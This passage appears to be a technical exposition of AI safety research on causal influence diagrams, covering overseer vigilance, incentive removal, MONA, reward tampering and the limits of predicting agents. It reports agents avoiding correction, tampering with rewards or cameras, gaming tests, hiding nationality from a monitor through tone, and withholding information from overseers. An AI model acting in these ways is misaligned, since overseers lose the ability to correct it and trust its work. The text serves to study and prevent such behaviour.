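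The requirement is so strict because the theorem covers every possible change of preferences, including ones that make a single lapse arbitrarily harmful. If the damage has a limit, the same proof gives a weaker guarantee. Suppose the system is obedient and cautious, the overseer lapses with probability δ, and continuing is never more than B worse than shutting down. The human's expected utility is then at least −δB. If the overseer lapses one time in 1,000 and B is 50, the expected loss is at most 0.05. Whether an overseer is vigilant enough therefore depends on the worst thing the system could do, which may be hard to know in advance.

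An overseer can always be vigilant by requesting shutdown every time, but then the system is useless. An overseer with better information about the system's plans can intervene less often, but someone still has to supervise the system constantly, which Carey and Everitt concede may be impractical. The guarantee also applies only to a particular person and situation, so a system that is safe with one overseer may not be safe with another.

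Even perfect vigilance leaves some room for manipulation, because it is defined only by how the overseer responds to what they can see. Carey and Everitt's claim that a cautious system that ensures vigilance cannot avoid shutdown by withholding information therefore seems too strong. In the example with one bad case in ten, suppose the system could tell the overseer which case it was in but doesn't. The overseer still counts as vigilant for letting it continue, because continuing is worth 0.4 on average. If the system had told them, they would have stopped it in the bad case, and their expected utility would have been 0.9.

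Carey and Everitt accept that a system could manipulate its overseer about matters other than shutdown, provided it did enough good at the same time. For example, it might cure cancer while manipulating the overseer into giving it more computing power. Letting it continue would still be better than shutting it down, so a vigilant overseer would not need to stop it.

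## Changing the design to remove a harmful incentive

An overseer has less to watch for if the system gains nothing by doing harm. Once a diagram shows how a harmful effect could raise a system's score, the designer can look for a change that breaks that connection. The table lists five kinds of change.

| Change | What the designer must know | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Hide an input | What the system would do without it | The harm still pays, or other inputs carry the same information |
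| Change what earns the score | A measure that doing harm cannot raise | The new measure includes the effects of past harm |
| Ignore a causal path | Which variables to protect, and how they would develop without the system's influence | The harm continues as a side effect |
| Shorten the horizon | How to judge a step without seeing its results | The harm pays off within one step |
| Block risky actions | How likely harm is under each plausible theory of the world | It blocks too much or too little |

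### Hiding an input

Hiding applicants' schools from the university's grade predictor removed its response incentive on race, but made its predictions useless for choosing between applicants. The recommender has no inputs to hide, so suppose it could identify the users whose opinions polarising posts would change, who make up half of all users in the original example. It would show polarising posts only to them, which would raise expected clicks from 0.40 to 0.425. Hiding this information would protect nobody, because the system would again show everyone polarising posts and change the same users' opinions.

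Hiding the information does help if polarising posts change the opinions of only one user in ten. A system that could identify these users would show them polarising posts and get 0.345 clicks, while one that couldn't would show everyone neutral posts and get 0.325.

### Changing what earns the score

In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt and colleagues proposed a repair that scores the recommender on the clicks each user would be expected to make if they still held the opinions they had on arrival. For a user who arrives moderate, neutral posts score 0.30 and polarising posts 0.25. For a user who arrives polarised, the scores are 0.55 and 0.50. Neutral posts score higher in both cases because changing the user's opinion no longer affects the score. The recommender still has an incentive to find posts people want to click on.

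The price is that real clicks fall from 0.40 per user to 0.325, or by almost a fifth.

As Kenton and colleagues pointed out, the repair can fail if the company trains the click predictor on past clicks. In this example, users in the old logs clicked on 40% of polarising posts and 32.5% of neutral ones. Three quarters of the clicks on polarising posts came from users who were polarised by the time they clicked. A predictor that learns these averages gives polarising posts the higher score, so the system goes back to polarising people.

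Everitt and colleagues warn about this and suggest training the predictor on posts that users see individually, before other posts have changed their opinions. That should work if opinions change slowly over many posts, but not in the numerical example, where seeing a post once changes a user's opinion before they decide whether to click.

### Ignoring a causal path

In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) turn this idea into a general method. They call part of the environment *delicate* if a suitable reward for it is hard to write and deliberately influencing it can easily do harm. A person's political beliefs are one example, since it may be unethical for a company to decide which beliefs its system should encourage. Another is the market price of an asset, which the law may forbid a trader to manipulate.

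A *path-specific objective* counts the effects of an action except those that pass through the delicate variables. Training with one takes three steps:

1. Choose a default action, ā.
2. Estimate the values that the delicate variables, Z, would take after the default action.
3. Score each possible action a as if Z had those values, while everything else responds to a as usual.

The score is the expected value of U with the action set to a and Z set to Z_ā. This is a nested counterfactual, like the one in the definition of an instrumental control incentive. No directed path then leads from the action through Z to the score, so the agent has no instrumental control incentive on Z.

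Suppose that, for the recommender, opinion is delicate and neutral posts are the default. As calculated earlier, neutral posts then score 0.325 and polarising posts score 0.275, so the system chooses neutral posts.

The result depends on the default. In the earlier variant where polarised users click on 60% of polarising posts, neutral posts score higher (0.325 to 0.285) if they are the default, but polarising posts score higher (0.460 to 0.450) if they are the default instead. A company that used its existing practice as the default would therefore have no reason to change it.

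Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways to estimate Z_ā. The best is to simulate a policy the designer trusts. If that is impossible, the designer can use a rule for how the delicate variables normally change, or hold them at their current values. With any of these methods, the incentive returns if the estimate depends on the agent's action.

In one example of the method, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way round earns 1 point. The short way earns 10, but a person is blocking it, and the agent can push them into a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person in and takes the short way. An agent with a path-specific objective, scored as if the person were still on the path, goes the long way. If the person falls in by accident, however, this agent takes the short way, because it responds to where the person actually is when it chooses.

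### Why influence continues without an incentive

Farquhar and his co-authors also tested the method on a simulated recommender built by other researchers. Small neural networks recommend 10 types of article to 10 types of user over 2,000 steps. Users who click come back more often, and all users grow more interested in whatever they see. Every 10 steps, copies of the most successful networks replace the least successful. This favours networks that make their users' tastes more predictable.

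The researchers treated users' preferences as delicate and changed the scores that decide which networks survive. Over 100 runs, all three ways of estimating Z_ā slowed the drift in preferences, with no meaningful loss of accuracy and less than 15% extra training time. But preferences still drifted. Some drift occurred even with random recommendations, and accurate ones increased it by repeatedly showing people topics they already liked.

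Removing an incentive makes a system safe only if the delicate variables are *stable*, meaning that actions not aimed at changing them are unlikely to do harm. Farquhar and colleagues compare a stable system to a puzzle box, which opens if someone presses the right spots but not if they use it as a mallet. One harmful example can show that a system is unstable, but they know of no general way to prove that a system is stable.

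The earlier variant in which users click on 30% of neutral posts and 40% of polarising ones, whatever their opinions, is unstable in this sense. Holding opinion fixed doesn't change either score, so the system still polarises half its users. A harm penalty could change the system's choice, because the penalty counts side effects as well.

Hidden differences between users can have a similar effect. In the earlier case where easily polarised users would click on 35% of polarising posts while still moderate, both kinds of post score 0.325 when opinion is held fixed. If the true rate is above 35%, polarising posts score higher, even though the system has no incentive to change anyone's opinion.

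### Reward tampering

An agent might also influence the process that scores it. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes tampering with the reward function, which is usually a computer program, from tampering with the information that the program receives.

To represent the first kind, they give the reward function its own node, Θ, at each time step. With S for the state of the world and R for the reward, the diagram contains two routes from an action to the next reward:

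- A₁ → S₂ → R₂, where the agent earns reward by changing the world;
- A₁ → Θ₂ → R₂, where it earns reward by changing the program.

In their example, an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area on a grid. The user wants diamonds, but the program starts out rewarding rocks. If the agent passes the user, the user corrects the program. The agent can also step on two squares that switch the rewards for rocks and diamonds between −1 and +1. The table shows what an optimal agent of each type does.

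| Objective | Behaviour |
|---|---|
| Maximise whatever reward the program gives | Sets both rewards to +1, then collects rocks and diamonds |
| Judge future states by the current program, and plan for later changes to it | Avoids the user and collects rocks |
| Judge future states by the current program, and ignore later changes to it | Lets the user correct the program, then collects diamonds |
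| Learn what the user wants, treating corrections as evidence | Goes to the user as soon as possible, then collects diamonds |
| Follow the program that would have resulted if the agent had behaved in a fixed, safe way | Works out that the user would have corrected the program, then collects diamonds |

The second and third agents use the same program to judge the future but treat their own later choices differently. The second foresees that a corrected program would make it stop collecting rocks, so it avoids correction. The third plans as if it would always follow its current program, so it gains nothing by preventing a correction. It also has no reason to seek one, so it might never be corrected if reaching the user required a detour.

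This solution assumes that changing the program affects only the agent's rewards. Everitt and colleagues point out that if it had other effects, an agent might change its program to convince others that it will cooperate.

The last two agents can plan for corrections without resisting them, but they need more information. For the fourth, the designer must supply an accurate account of how the user's behaviour reflects what they want. If the account is wrong, the agent may ignore a valid correction. The agent may also gather information in unacceptable ways, for example by forcefully interrogating the user. The fifth must predict what the user would have done in a situation that never occurred, and may ignore a real correction that the user would not have made in that situation.

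The diagram represents tampering with the program's inputs by including a node for how observations depend on the world. In the grid example, the agent can in effect tape pictures of diamonds to its camera. One remedy is to reward the agent for what it believes about the world instead of what the camera shows. An agent that has taped up a picture knows that no diamond is there, so the picture would not increase its reward. This works only if the reward function can interpret the agent's beliefs correctly. Otherwise, the agent may get more reward by entering belief states that the function misinterprets.

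### Comparing training schemes

Diagrams can also show how proposed training schemes differ before anyone builds them. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) contains about a dozen such diagrams. The last column of the table shows the result of applying the path test to five of them.

| Scheme | What determines the score | What the system might gain by influencing |
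|---|---|---|
| Reward modelling | A model trained on human feedback | The feedback |
| Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning | The person's true preferences | The person's actions, but not their preferences |
| Prediction | Whether the prediction comes true | The outcome, if people act on the prediction |
| Counterfactual oracle | Whether the prediction would have come true if nobody had read it | Nothing in the actual world |
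| Debate between two systems | Which system the user finds more convincing | The user's judgement |

In reward modelling, people's preferences affect the score only through their feedback, so a system could raise its score by changing the feedback. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, preferences determine the score directly.

The two prediction schemes differ by one causal path, which runs from the prediction through readers' reactions to the score. If a trusted system predicts that a company's shares will be worthless in a week, investors might panic and bankrupt the company, making the prediction correct. A counterfactual oracle has no incentive to cause a panic, because its score depends on what would have happened if nobody had read its prediction.

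These diagrams assume that training under each scheme produces an agent that pursues its score. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that actual behaviour will also depend on the algorithm and the task.

### Shortening the horizon

Some harmful strategies benefit the agent only later. Suppose the recommender chooses posts in two successive weeks, and a post changes a user's opinion only after the user has decided whether to click.

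| Posts in week 1 | Posts in week 2 | Clicks in week 1 | Clicks in week 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Neutral | 0.325 | 0.325 | 0.650 |
| Polarising | Neutral | 0.275 | 0.450 | 0.725 |

A system that maximises clicks over both weeks polarises users in the first week and gets more clicks in the second, while one that maximises only the current week's clicks shows neutral posts in both.

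The drawback is that a short-sighted system also ignores useful long-term plans. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, a paper from Google DeepMind, address this by adding an overseer's approval. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". At each step, the system chooses the action with the highest value of

immediate reward + approval

where approval is the overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later. The overseer must make this estimate without seeing the action's actual results. The system can then learn long-term plans that make sense to the overseer, but gains nothing from plans whose benefits only it can foresee.

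Farquhar and colleagues use a causal influence diagram to prove that such a system has no control incentive on later states or rewards, whereas an ordinary reinforcement learner does. They compare the two methods in three experiments on *reward hacking*, which is when a system earns a high reward in a way its designers would not want. Researchers have also seen reward hacking in current models.

- **Writing tests.** A language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, writes tests for a program and then writes the program. It earns reward for correct tests, whether or not they cover the whole problem, and for code that passes them. With ordinary training, it learned to write very simple tests that bad code could pass. With MONA, its measured reward was lower, but its code did better on separate, high-quality tests.
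- **Deciding on loans.** The same model rewrites a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decides using only the rewritten version. In the artificial data, the correct decision always matches nationality, but matches the applicant's cash flow only 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to signal nationality through its tone, describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. When the researchers changed only the stated nationality, its performance dropped sharply. The model trained with MONA was unaffected.
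- **Blocking a camera.** An agent on a grid should push one block into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it sees a block go in. An agent with a long horizon learned to block the camera's view and push in both blocks, but the MONA agent did not.

In the first two experiments, both methods used the same rewards, so the improvement came from the shorter horizon rather than better supervision. The loan experiment also had a monitor that penalised any mention of nationality, but it seems to have mattered little. In one run the researchers accidentally rewarded the model for mentioning nationality, and the ordinary model still hid nationality in the tone.

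The protection disappeared when approval depended on results. In one version of the loan experiment, a frozen copy of the model made a decision from each rewritten application, and approval depended on how good that decision was. The model again learned to signal nationality through its tone, because the frozen copy responded to that signal.

MONA also doesn't prevent harm that pays off within a single step. In the original recommender example, opinions change before users click, so polarising posts still score higher on immediate clicks alone (0.40 versus 0.325). Similarly, a coding model could write a program that just lists the expected answers to the tests. The system may also gain by misleading the overseer about whether an action is a good idea.

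Another drawback is that the system cannot learn good strategies that its overseer does not recognize as good. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move by the Go program AlphaGo in 2016 that looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. They recommend MONA for future systems whose plans people cannot evaluate, not for the systems of early 2025, for which they thought ordinary monitoring would usually be enough.

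### Blocking actions that may do harm

A designer can also leave the agent's incentives alone and check each action before the agent takes it. This check requires the probability that the action will do harm, which depends on how the world works. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, look for an upper bound on this probability when several theories fit the data.

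| Theory | Probability of the theory, given the data | Chance that the action does harm if the theory is true |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 1% |
| B | 0.25 | 4% |
| C | 0.05 | 30% |

The average chance of harm, weighted by the probability of each theory, is 3.2%. A check that blocks actions above 5% would therefore allow this one, which would be a mistake if theory C were true.

The first of their two main theorems uses the theory whose two numbers have the largest product. Here that is C, at 0.015, so the estimate is 30% and the check blocks the action. The theorem states that, after enough data, the true chance of harm is never higher than this estimate. It assumes that the observations are independent and come from one unchanging source, and it doesn't specify how much data is enough.

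The second theorem drops those assumptions about the data. It ranks the theories from most to least probable and keeps each one whose probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of that theory and those above it. The estimate is the highest chance of harm under any theory it keeps. With α at 0.1, it keeps A and B, and the estimate is 4%. With α at 0.04, it also keeps C, and the estimate is 30%. The theorem guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true chance of harm never exceeds the estimate at any time, provided that

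α < δ × (the probability given to the true theory before seeing any data)

Both theorems require the true theory to be on the list. The second also requires a very small α if the list is long. With 1,000 equally likely theories and δ at 0.05, α must be below 0.00005, so the check has to include very improbable theories.

Bengio and colleagues tested both rules on a simulated gambling machine with 10 arms. Each arm pays a different average amount, which the agent has to learn. If a payment is too high, the machine explodes and the episode ends, so the agent's goal conflicts with safety. Over 10,000 episodes, a very small α prevented most explosions but blocked almost every action, so the agent earned little. With α close to 1, explosions were frequent. Intermediate values did about as well as averaging over the theories. The first theorem's rule was about as cautious as the second's with a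 small α, although the test did not meet the first theorem's assumptions.

The test also shows that a low limit on the risk of each action can still allow a high total risk. If an agent takes 25 actions, each with a 10% chance of causing an explosion, the chance of at least one explosion is about 93%.

The bound also requires a trustworthy record of harm. One theory might predict when harm occurs, and another when the system records it. While the record is accurate, both theories fit the data equally well. If α is small enough, the check keeps both and can block the first attempt to tamper with the record, provided that tampering is harmful under the theory about real harm.

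### Systems without an editable causal model

Most of these methods assume that the designer has a causal model, but most current systems don't contain one that a designer can edit. A language model or a large recommender is a neural network with millions or billions of learned numbers. None of these numbers is labelled as the user's opinion, and there is no arrow from opinion to clicks to delete. The designer can change the network's inputs, the score used in training, or what happens to its outputs, but any causal model that guides these changes has to come from outside the network.

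A path-specific objective requires the designer to build a separate model of the users. In *Path-Specific Objectives*, Farquhar and colleagues accept that it is often unclear how to divide the world into variables, and that beliefs and preferences are hard to observe. When effects extend over more than one step, experiments alone generally cannot determine the training score, so the designer needs a simulator or further assumptions. Any error in these also affects the score.

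The choice of learning algorithm may instead produce some of the desired behaviour. The reward-tampering paper by Everitt and colleagues cites analyses suggesting that Q-learning, a common method, may naturally ignore later changes to its reward function. Some versions of a similar method, SARSA, may plan for these changes and so have an incentive to resist correction.

A designer needs less causal knowledge to use MONA than to use a path-specific objective, which helps explain why MONA could be tested on language models. The designer has to divide the task into steps and find an overseer who can judge each one, but doesn't have to list the variables that the system might misuse. The steps must be short enough that no single step can do unacceptable damage, and the designer may not know how short that is for a very capable system.

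The Bayesian check needs probabilities for many complete theories of the world, which would take too much computation to calculate exactly for a realistic problem. Bengio and colleagues propose training neural networks to estimate them. The theorems do not cover errors in these estimates, and an agent might learn to find actions whose risk the estimator understates.

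## How far an agent's actions can be predicted in theory

A designer who hides an input from a system or shortens its horizon relies on a prediction of what the system will then do. A prediction from a diagram depends on three assumptions, and in the recommender example, it could be wrong if any one of them is false.

- **The utility is right.** A recommender that maximises clicks shows polarising posts. If training had left it valuing only the clicks of moderate users, polarising posts would score 0.10 and neutral posts 0.27, so it would show neutral ones.
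- **The agent chooses well.** The two kinds of post differ by only 0.075 expected clicks. A system that can't tell apart options less than 0.1 apart might show either.
- **Its beliefs match the modelled world.** If the system believed that polarising posts polarise only 20% of users, it would show neutral posts.

Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, illustrates the point about beliefs with a pizza delivery drone. Its goal is harmless, but if its map marks a highway as the delivery address, it will set the pizza down in traffic.

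Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) find in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* that an observer may be unable to predict what an agent will do when conditions change, even if all three assumptions hold in the conditions where the agent has been observed.

### Grounded agents

Bellot and his co-authors represent an agent's beliefs as a structural causal model, which may differ from the true one. The agent is *grounded* in an environment if its model gives the right probabilities for the results of every action there:

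P̂_d(V) = P_d(V) for every action d

Here P̂ stands for the agent's beliefs, P for the true probabilities, and V for all the observed variables, including the utility. An observer can estimate P from records of what the agent saw, what it did and what happened, if the agent sometimes takes each action in each situation.

Grounding fixes the probabilities but not the functions that produce them. A grounded agent could believe either of the two earlier versions of the recommender's model, which had the same click and polarisation rates but differed in which users neutral posts would polarise.

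In the theory, the agent learns when its environment changes, works out the consequences in its own model and takes the action with the highest expected utility. The theory therefore doesn't cover a system with a frozen policy and no information about the change.

The observer doesn't know which model the agent uses, so they have to consider every model that fits the records. For each one, the *preference gap* between actions d and d* is

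Δ = E[Y | do(shift), do(d), c] − E[Y | do(shift), do(d*), c]

where Y is the utility, on a scale from 0 to 1, "shift" is the change in the environment, and c is what the agent sees before it acts. The agent is *weakly predictable* if the observer can rule out at least one action, because some alternative has higher expected utility in every model that fits. It is *strongly predictable* if a single action is best in all of these models, so that the observer can name the agent's choice. If there are only two actions, the two conditions are the same.

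### The medical example

In the main example, an AI chooses between two treatments, here called the old and the new. Two models of the patients fit the records equally well, and both divide patients into five equally common kinds.

| Kind | Usual blood pressure | What works at the usual blood pressure | What works at high blood pressure, first model | What works at high blood pressure, second model |
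|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | High | New | New | New |
| 2 | Normal | New | Neither | Old |
| 3 | Normal | Old | New | Old |
| 4 | High | Both | Both | Both |
| 5 | Normal | Neither | New | Old |

In ordinary conditions, the new treatment works for everyone with high blood pressure, and the old one works for half of them. A grounded AI therefore gives these patients the new treatment, whichever model it has.

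Now an outside cause, such as another drug, gives every patient high blood pressure. In the first model, the old treatment works for 20% of patients and the new one for 80%. In the second, the old treatment works for 80% and the new one for 40%. An AI with the first model will choose the new treatment and one with the second will choose the old, although they behaved identically before. The models disagree only about patients of kinds 2, 3 and 5, whom nobody has seen with high blood pressure.

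### When an observer can rule out an action

The first theorem covers changes that fix some variables Z at known values z. It compares the lowest expected utility that an action could have with the highest that an alternative could have. Both depend on three figures, which the observer takes from the records of each action:

- m is the action's average utility in cases where the agent saw c and Z already had the values z;
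- p is the share of all cases that were of this kind;
- r is the share of all cases in which Z had some other value.

The two limits for an action d are then

Low(d) = mp / (p + r)

High(d) = (mp + r) / (p + r)

A grounded agent is weakly predictable exactly when Low(d) is greater than High(d*) for some pair of actions d and d*. The records don't show how the cases counted in r would turn out under z, so Low is the value if they all go badly and High is the value if they all go well. Bellot and colleagues construct models that fit the records and reach these values, which proves that no tighter bounds are possible without further assumptions.

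In the medical example, the denominators equal 1 because the AI sees only blood pressure. The new treatment's success rate could be between 0.4 and 1.0, and the old one's between 0.2 and 0.8. The new treatment's advantage is therefore at least 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4, and the old one's is at least 0.2 − 1.0 = −0.8. Both lower bounds are negative, so the observer can't rule out either treatment. The records still narrow the range, since without them both lower bounds would be −1.

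A simpler case shows how much the theorem demands. Let a share s of cases already have the value z, whichever action the agent takes. Within that share, let d succeed at rate a, and d* at rate b. If the agent sees nothing else, the gap is at least

s(a − b) − (1 − s)

This is positive only when s is above one half, even if d always works and d* never does. In the medical example, a − b is 0.5, so the observer could predict the AI's choice only if more than two thirds of patients already had high blood pressure. The observer can therefore predict the agent's choice under new conditions only if the agent already encounters those conditions most of the time, and the situations that worry safety researchers are often rarer than that.

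In the recommender example, a causal diagram yields a prediction where the theorem alone does not. If a television campaign polarises every user, the theorem places expected clicks between 0.30 and 0.70 for polarising posts and between 0.055 and 0.955 for neutral ones. These ranges overlap, so the recommender could choose either. The original model gives exact figures of 0.50 for polarising posts and 0.55 for neutral ones, and so predicts neutral posts, but only because it assumes that no hidden factor affects both opinions and clicks. The prediction is right only if the agent believes this too, and neither its past choices nor their results can confirm that it does.

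### Changes that nobody has specified

Often the agent knows that something will change but not exactly how. For example, a hospital might tell a medical AI that patients at its new site have different blood pressure, without any figures. For changes of this kind, Bellot and colleagues' third theorem states that the agent is never even weakly predictable. For every pair of actions, the only bounds are

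−1 ≤ Δ ≤ 1

and models that fit the records can reach both ends.

The five kinds of patient show why. The AI might believe that kinds 3, 4 and 5 will switch to the blood pressure they don't usually have, and that only the new treatment will then work for them. Kinds 1 and 2 stay as they are, so the new treatment works for everybody and the old one for nobody. Or it might believe that every kind except 3 will switch, and that only the old treatment will work. These beliefs are far-fetched, but the records can't rule them out, because each kind appears there with only one level of blood pressure.

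Some information about the new conditions helps with prediction. If both the AI and the observer know that 90% of the new patients have high blood pressure, compared with 40% of the old ones, the new treatment's advantage is at least −0.55, though the old treatment's advantage could still be as low as −1. These figures come from a fourth theorem, whose bounds are not always the tightest possible, so an agent may be predictable even when the theorem doesn't show it.

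### What loosens and tightens the bounds

The table shows how the bounds change when the observer relaxes the assumptions about the AI. In each row, an outside cause gives every patient high blood pressure.

| What the observer assumes about the AI | New treatment's advantage is at least | Old treatment's advantage is at least |
|---|---|---|
| Its beliefs are correct in familiar conditions | −0.40 | −0.80 |
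| Its beliefs are roughly correct | −0.55 | −0.88 |
| It pursues a proxy for patients' health | −0.64 | −0.82 |

"Roughly correct" means the AI's probability for any event is within 0.1 of the true probability. Bellot and colleagues estimated the second row by sampling beliefs within that distance and taking the lowest result. The exact minimums are slightly lower, at −0.60 and −0.90, because the AI could be wrong by the full 0.1 about both treatments.

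In the third row, the AI judges health by a proxy that agrees with the real measure for at least 90% of healthy patients. Raising this to 100% would still give a bound of −0.60 for the new treatment, because the proxy might also count sick patients as healthy. If the observer knows nothing about how the proxy relates to the real measure, both bounds return to −1.

An observer can also allow for an agent that doesn't always pick the best action. Such an agent might reliably reject an action only if an alternative is better by more than some margin λ. To rule out an action, the observer then needs a guaranteed gap greater than λ instead of greater than zero.

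Evidence from other environments tightens the bounds. The second theorem covers an agent that is grounded in several environments, in each of which an experimenter has already fixed some of the variables that the new change will fix. The observer calculates Low and High separately for each environment, treating only the remaining variables as new. The agent is weakly predictable exactly when

Low_i(d) > High_j(d*)

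for some pair of actions and some environments i and j, which may be the same.

In an invented example, the change puts every patient on a low-salt diet and gives them all high blood pressure. For patients with both the diet and high blood pressure, the new treatment always works, and the old one works half the time. If 30% of ordinary patients have both, the new treatment's advantage is at least 0.3 × 0.5 − 0.7 = −0.55. At a second hospital, where everyone is already on the diet, 80% have high blood pressure, so the same calculation gives at least 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.20. Because this lower bound is positive, an observer with the second hospital's records can predict that the AI will choose the new treatment.

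Knowledge of the causal structure also narrows the bounds. For example, fewer models fit if the AI believes that blood pressure and health have no hidden common cause once some other measured variable is known.

One objection is that the theorems are too pessimistic, because they count every model that fits, however strange. Bengio et al. propose a check that instead gives each theory a probability. An observer who thinks trained systems tend to learn simple models could likewise give each model a probability, and might then make confident predictions. But the observer would need evidence about which models training tends to produce, and past behaviour can't provide it if all the models imply the same behaviour.

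The theorems also assume unlimited data and a world without feedback loops. They don't apply to an AI that refuses certain actions whatever their expected utility. Such refusals could make the AI easier to predict if they continued in the new conditions.

### Fairness and harm as the agent sees them

An observer might also want to know whether an AI believes its decisions are fair. Bellot and colleagues adapt counterfactual fairness to this question, comparing expected utility instead of decisions. Their measure is how much better or worse the AI believes the outcome would be if people in group z₀ belonged to group z₁ instead. By their definition, the AI intends to be fair if this difference is always zero.

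An AI's behaviour provably can't show whether it intends to be unfair. If 70% of people in group z₀ have good outcomes, the AI might believe that changing their group would give all of them good outcomes or none of them. The change it expects in the proportion of good outcomes could therefore be anything from −0.7 to 0.3. This range always has a width of 1 and includes zero, so an observer can never conclude that the AI intends to be unfair, or that it is close to being fair.

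An appendix considers *direct discrimination*, the effect of group membership when everything else stays fixed. Bellot and colleagues present this as a contrast, since behaviour does place some limits on it. But the limits don't help much with the main question, because the range is never narrower than 1, and one can check from the formulas that it always includes zero.

Harm is easier to infer, although the bounds in the conference version of the paper are wrong. When welfare is either 0 or 1, the paper defines the perceived harm of an action as the probability that the person would be well off under the baseline but not under the action. The printed bounds are instead for the probability that the person would be well off under both. If two treatments always work, the printed bounds imply that choosing one over the other harms everybody. The correct bounds are those given earlier for the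 probability of harm. A grounded recommender must therefore believe that polarising posts leave between 50% and 60% of users worse off than neutral posts would. The printed bounds would give 30% to 40%.

### Why capable agents must have learned a model

So far, we have assumed that the agent's beliefs are correct. In a separate line of work, researchers try to derive this from the agent's abilities. Bellot and colleagues list three conditions that lead an agent to have a model of the world: adapting to many changes in the environment, having rational preferences between interventions, and achieving many different goals.

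Richens and Everitt proved in *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024) that an agent must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment if it performs nearly as well as possible under a large enough set of changes to that environment. The model is exact if the agent is optimal.

For example, the university's grade predictor predicts "bad" for applicants from the weaker school, whose chance of a good grade is 0.4. If an experimenter gives a good grade to a random share q of these applicants, regardless of their work, and lets the predictor adapt, an optimal predictor switches to "good" when q passes one sixth. At q = 1/6, the chance of a good grade is 1/6 + 5/6 × 0.4 = 0.5. An observer who sees the switch happen there can calculate that the original chance was 0.4.

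The theorem requires the agent to perform well under a great many such changes. It also assumes that the agent's decision doesn't affect the other variables that determine its utility. This holds for the grade predictor but not for the recommender, whose posts change users' opinions.

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that can achieve many goals in one environment. The environment has finitely many states, and the agent can see the current state and get from any state to any other. The chance of moving to a given state depends only on the current state and the action, and doesn't change over time. A goal is a sequence of up to n steps, or a choice between several such sequences. For every goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

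They prove that one can then calculate an estimate P̂ of every transition probability P from the agent's choices alone, with an error of at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

The proof gives the agent a series of either-or goals. In a simplified example, the mouse on the ice tries to go right 100 times, starting from the middle each time. Before it starts, it must press one of two levers. The left lever earns cheese if the mouse ends up on the right at most k times, and the right lever earns cheese if it does so more than k times. A capable mouse presses the right lever when k is below about 75 and the left lever when k is higher, which shows that it ends up on its chosen side about 75% of the time.

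The next table gives the largest possible error for a transition with a probability of one half.

| Longest goal (n) | Agent always does as well as possible (δ = 0) | Agent may succeed only a quarter as often as possible (δ = 0.75) |
|---|---|---|
| 11 steps | 0.22 | 0.45 |
| 51 steps | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 201 steps | 0.05 | 0.10 |

So even an agent that often fails must have a fairly accurate model if it can pursue long enough goals. But the bound allows large relative errors about rare events. An agent that never fails on goals of up to 51 steps could still be wrong by 2 percentage points about a transition with a probability of 1%. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that a capable agent knows about an unlikely disaster.

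The result also doesn't extend to agents that pursue only goals they can reach with their next action. Such an agent needs to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely it is to work. Richens and colleagues prove that even if the agent always chooses optimally, its choices can't be used to derive informative bounds on the transition probabilities.

### Objections to the world-model theorems

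Richens and colleagues acknowledge that many successful systems have no explicit model of the world, but argue that such a system's policy must contain one implicitly if the system is general enough. They are replying to the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model and that intelligent behaviour can emerge from acting and perceiving without any internal representation.

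How far this answers Brooks depends on what "contain" means. The theorem shows that someone could reconstruct the transition probabilities from the agent's choices, but not that the agent stores them in one place or uses them to plan. Richens and colleagues call learning the policy "informationally equivalent" to learning a model, a claim that a follower of Brooks could accept.

A more practical objection is that real environments change and are only partly visible. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that can observe only part of their environment.

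### Having a model and being able to read it

These theorems are consistent with the limits on prediction, even though it may seem that anyone with an accurate model should be able to predict an agent that also has one. The limits come from factors the agent can't observe and from combinations that have never occurred. If the medical AI could see which kind each patient was, and each kind sometimes had high blood pressure, the records would show what happens in every case, and the two models could not both fit them. The 2025 world-model theorem assumes conditions like these.

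Even when the world-model theorem applies, an observer needs unusual access to the agent to read its world model, because they have to give it many artificial goals and see what it does with each. This may be possible with a robot that follows instructions, but the recommender takes no instructions and has only the goal it learned in training.

The observer also needs to know the agent's goal. Richens and colleagues describe a triangle in which any two corners determine the third, at least approximately:

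- a goal and a model determine a policy, which is how planning works;
- a policy and a model help to identify a goal, which is the aim of inverse reinforcement learning;
- a policy and a goal determine a model, which is their own result.

Someone who has seen only an agent's policy can't be sure of its beliefs or its utility function. If a grade predictor predicts "good" for every applicant, the reason may be a belief that most applicants will do well, or a utility function that penalizes a wrong "bad" more than a wrong "good".

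An observer might try to predict a system's actions by looking inside it or by asking it. Levine notes that even the engineers who build today's systems often can't understand how those systems reach their conclusions, except by reading the systems' written reasoning. Bellot and colleagues mention asking a language model what it would do after a given change, but add that its answer may not match its behaviour.

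### Which decision theory the agent follows

Agents with the same utility and the same beliefs can still choose differently, because there is more than one way to calculate the expected utility of an action. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, use diagrams with mechanism variables to compare the main ones:

- *Causal decision theory* treats the action as an intervention, which reveals nothing about its causes.
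- *Evidential decision theory* treats the action as evidence, as an outsider would on seeing it.
- *Functional decision theory* intervenes on the rule that produces the action, which may also affect other systems that use the same rule.

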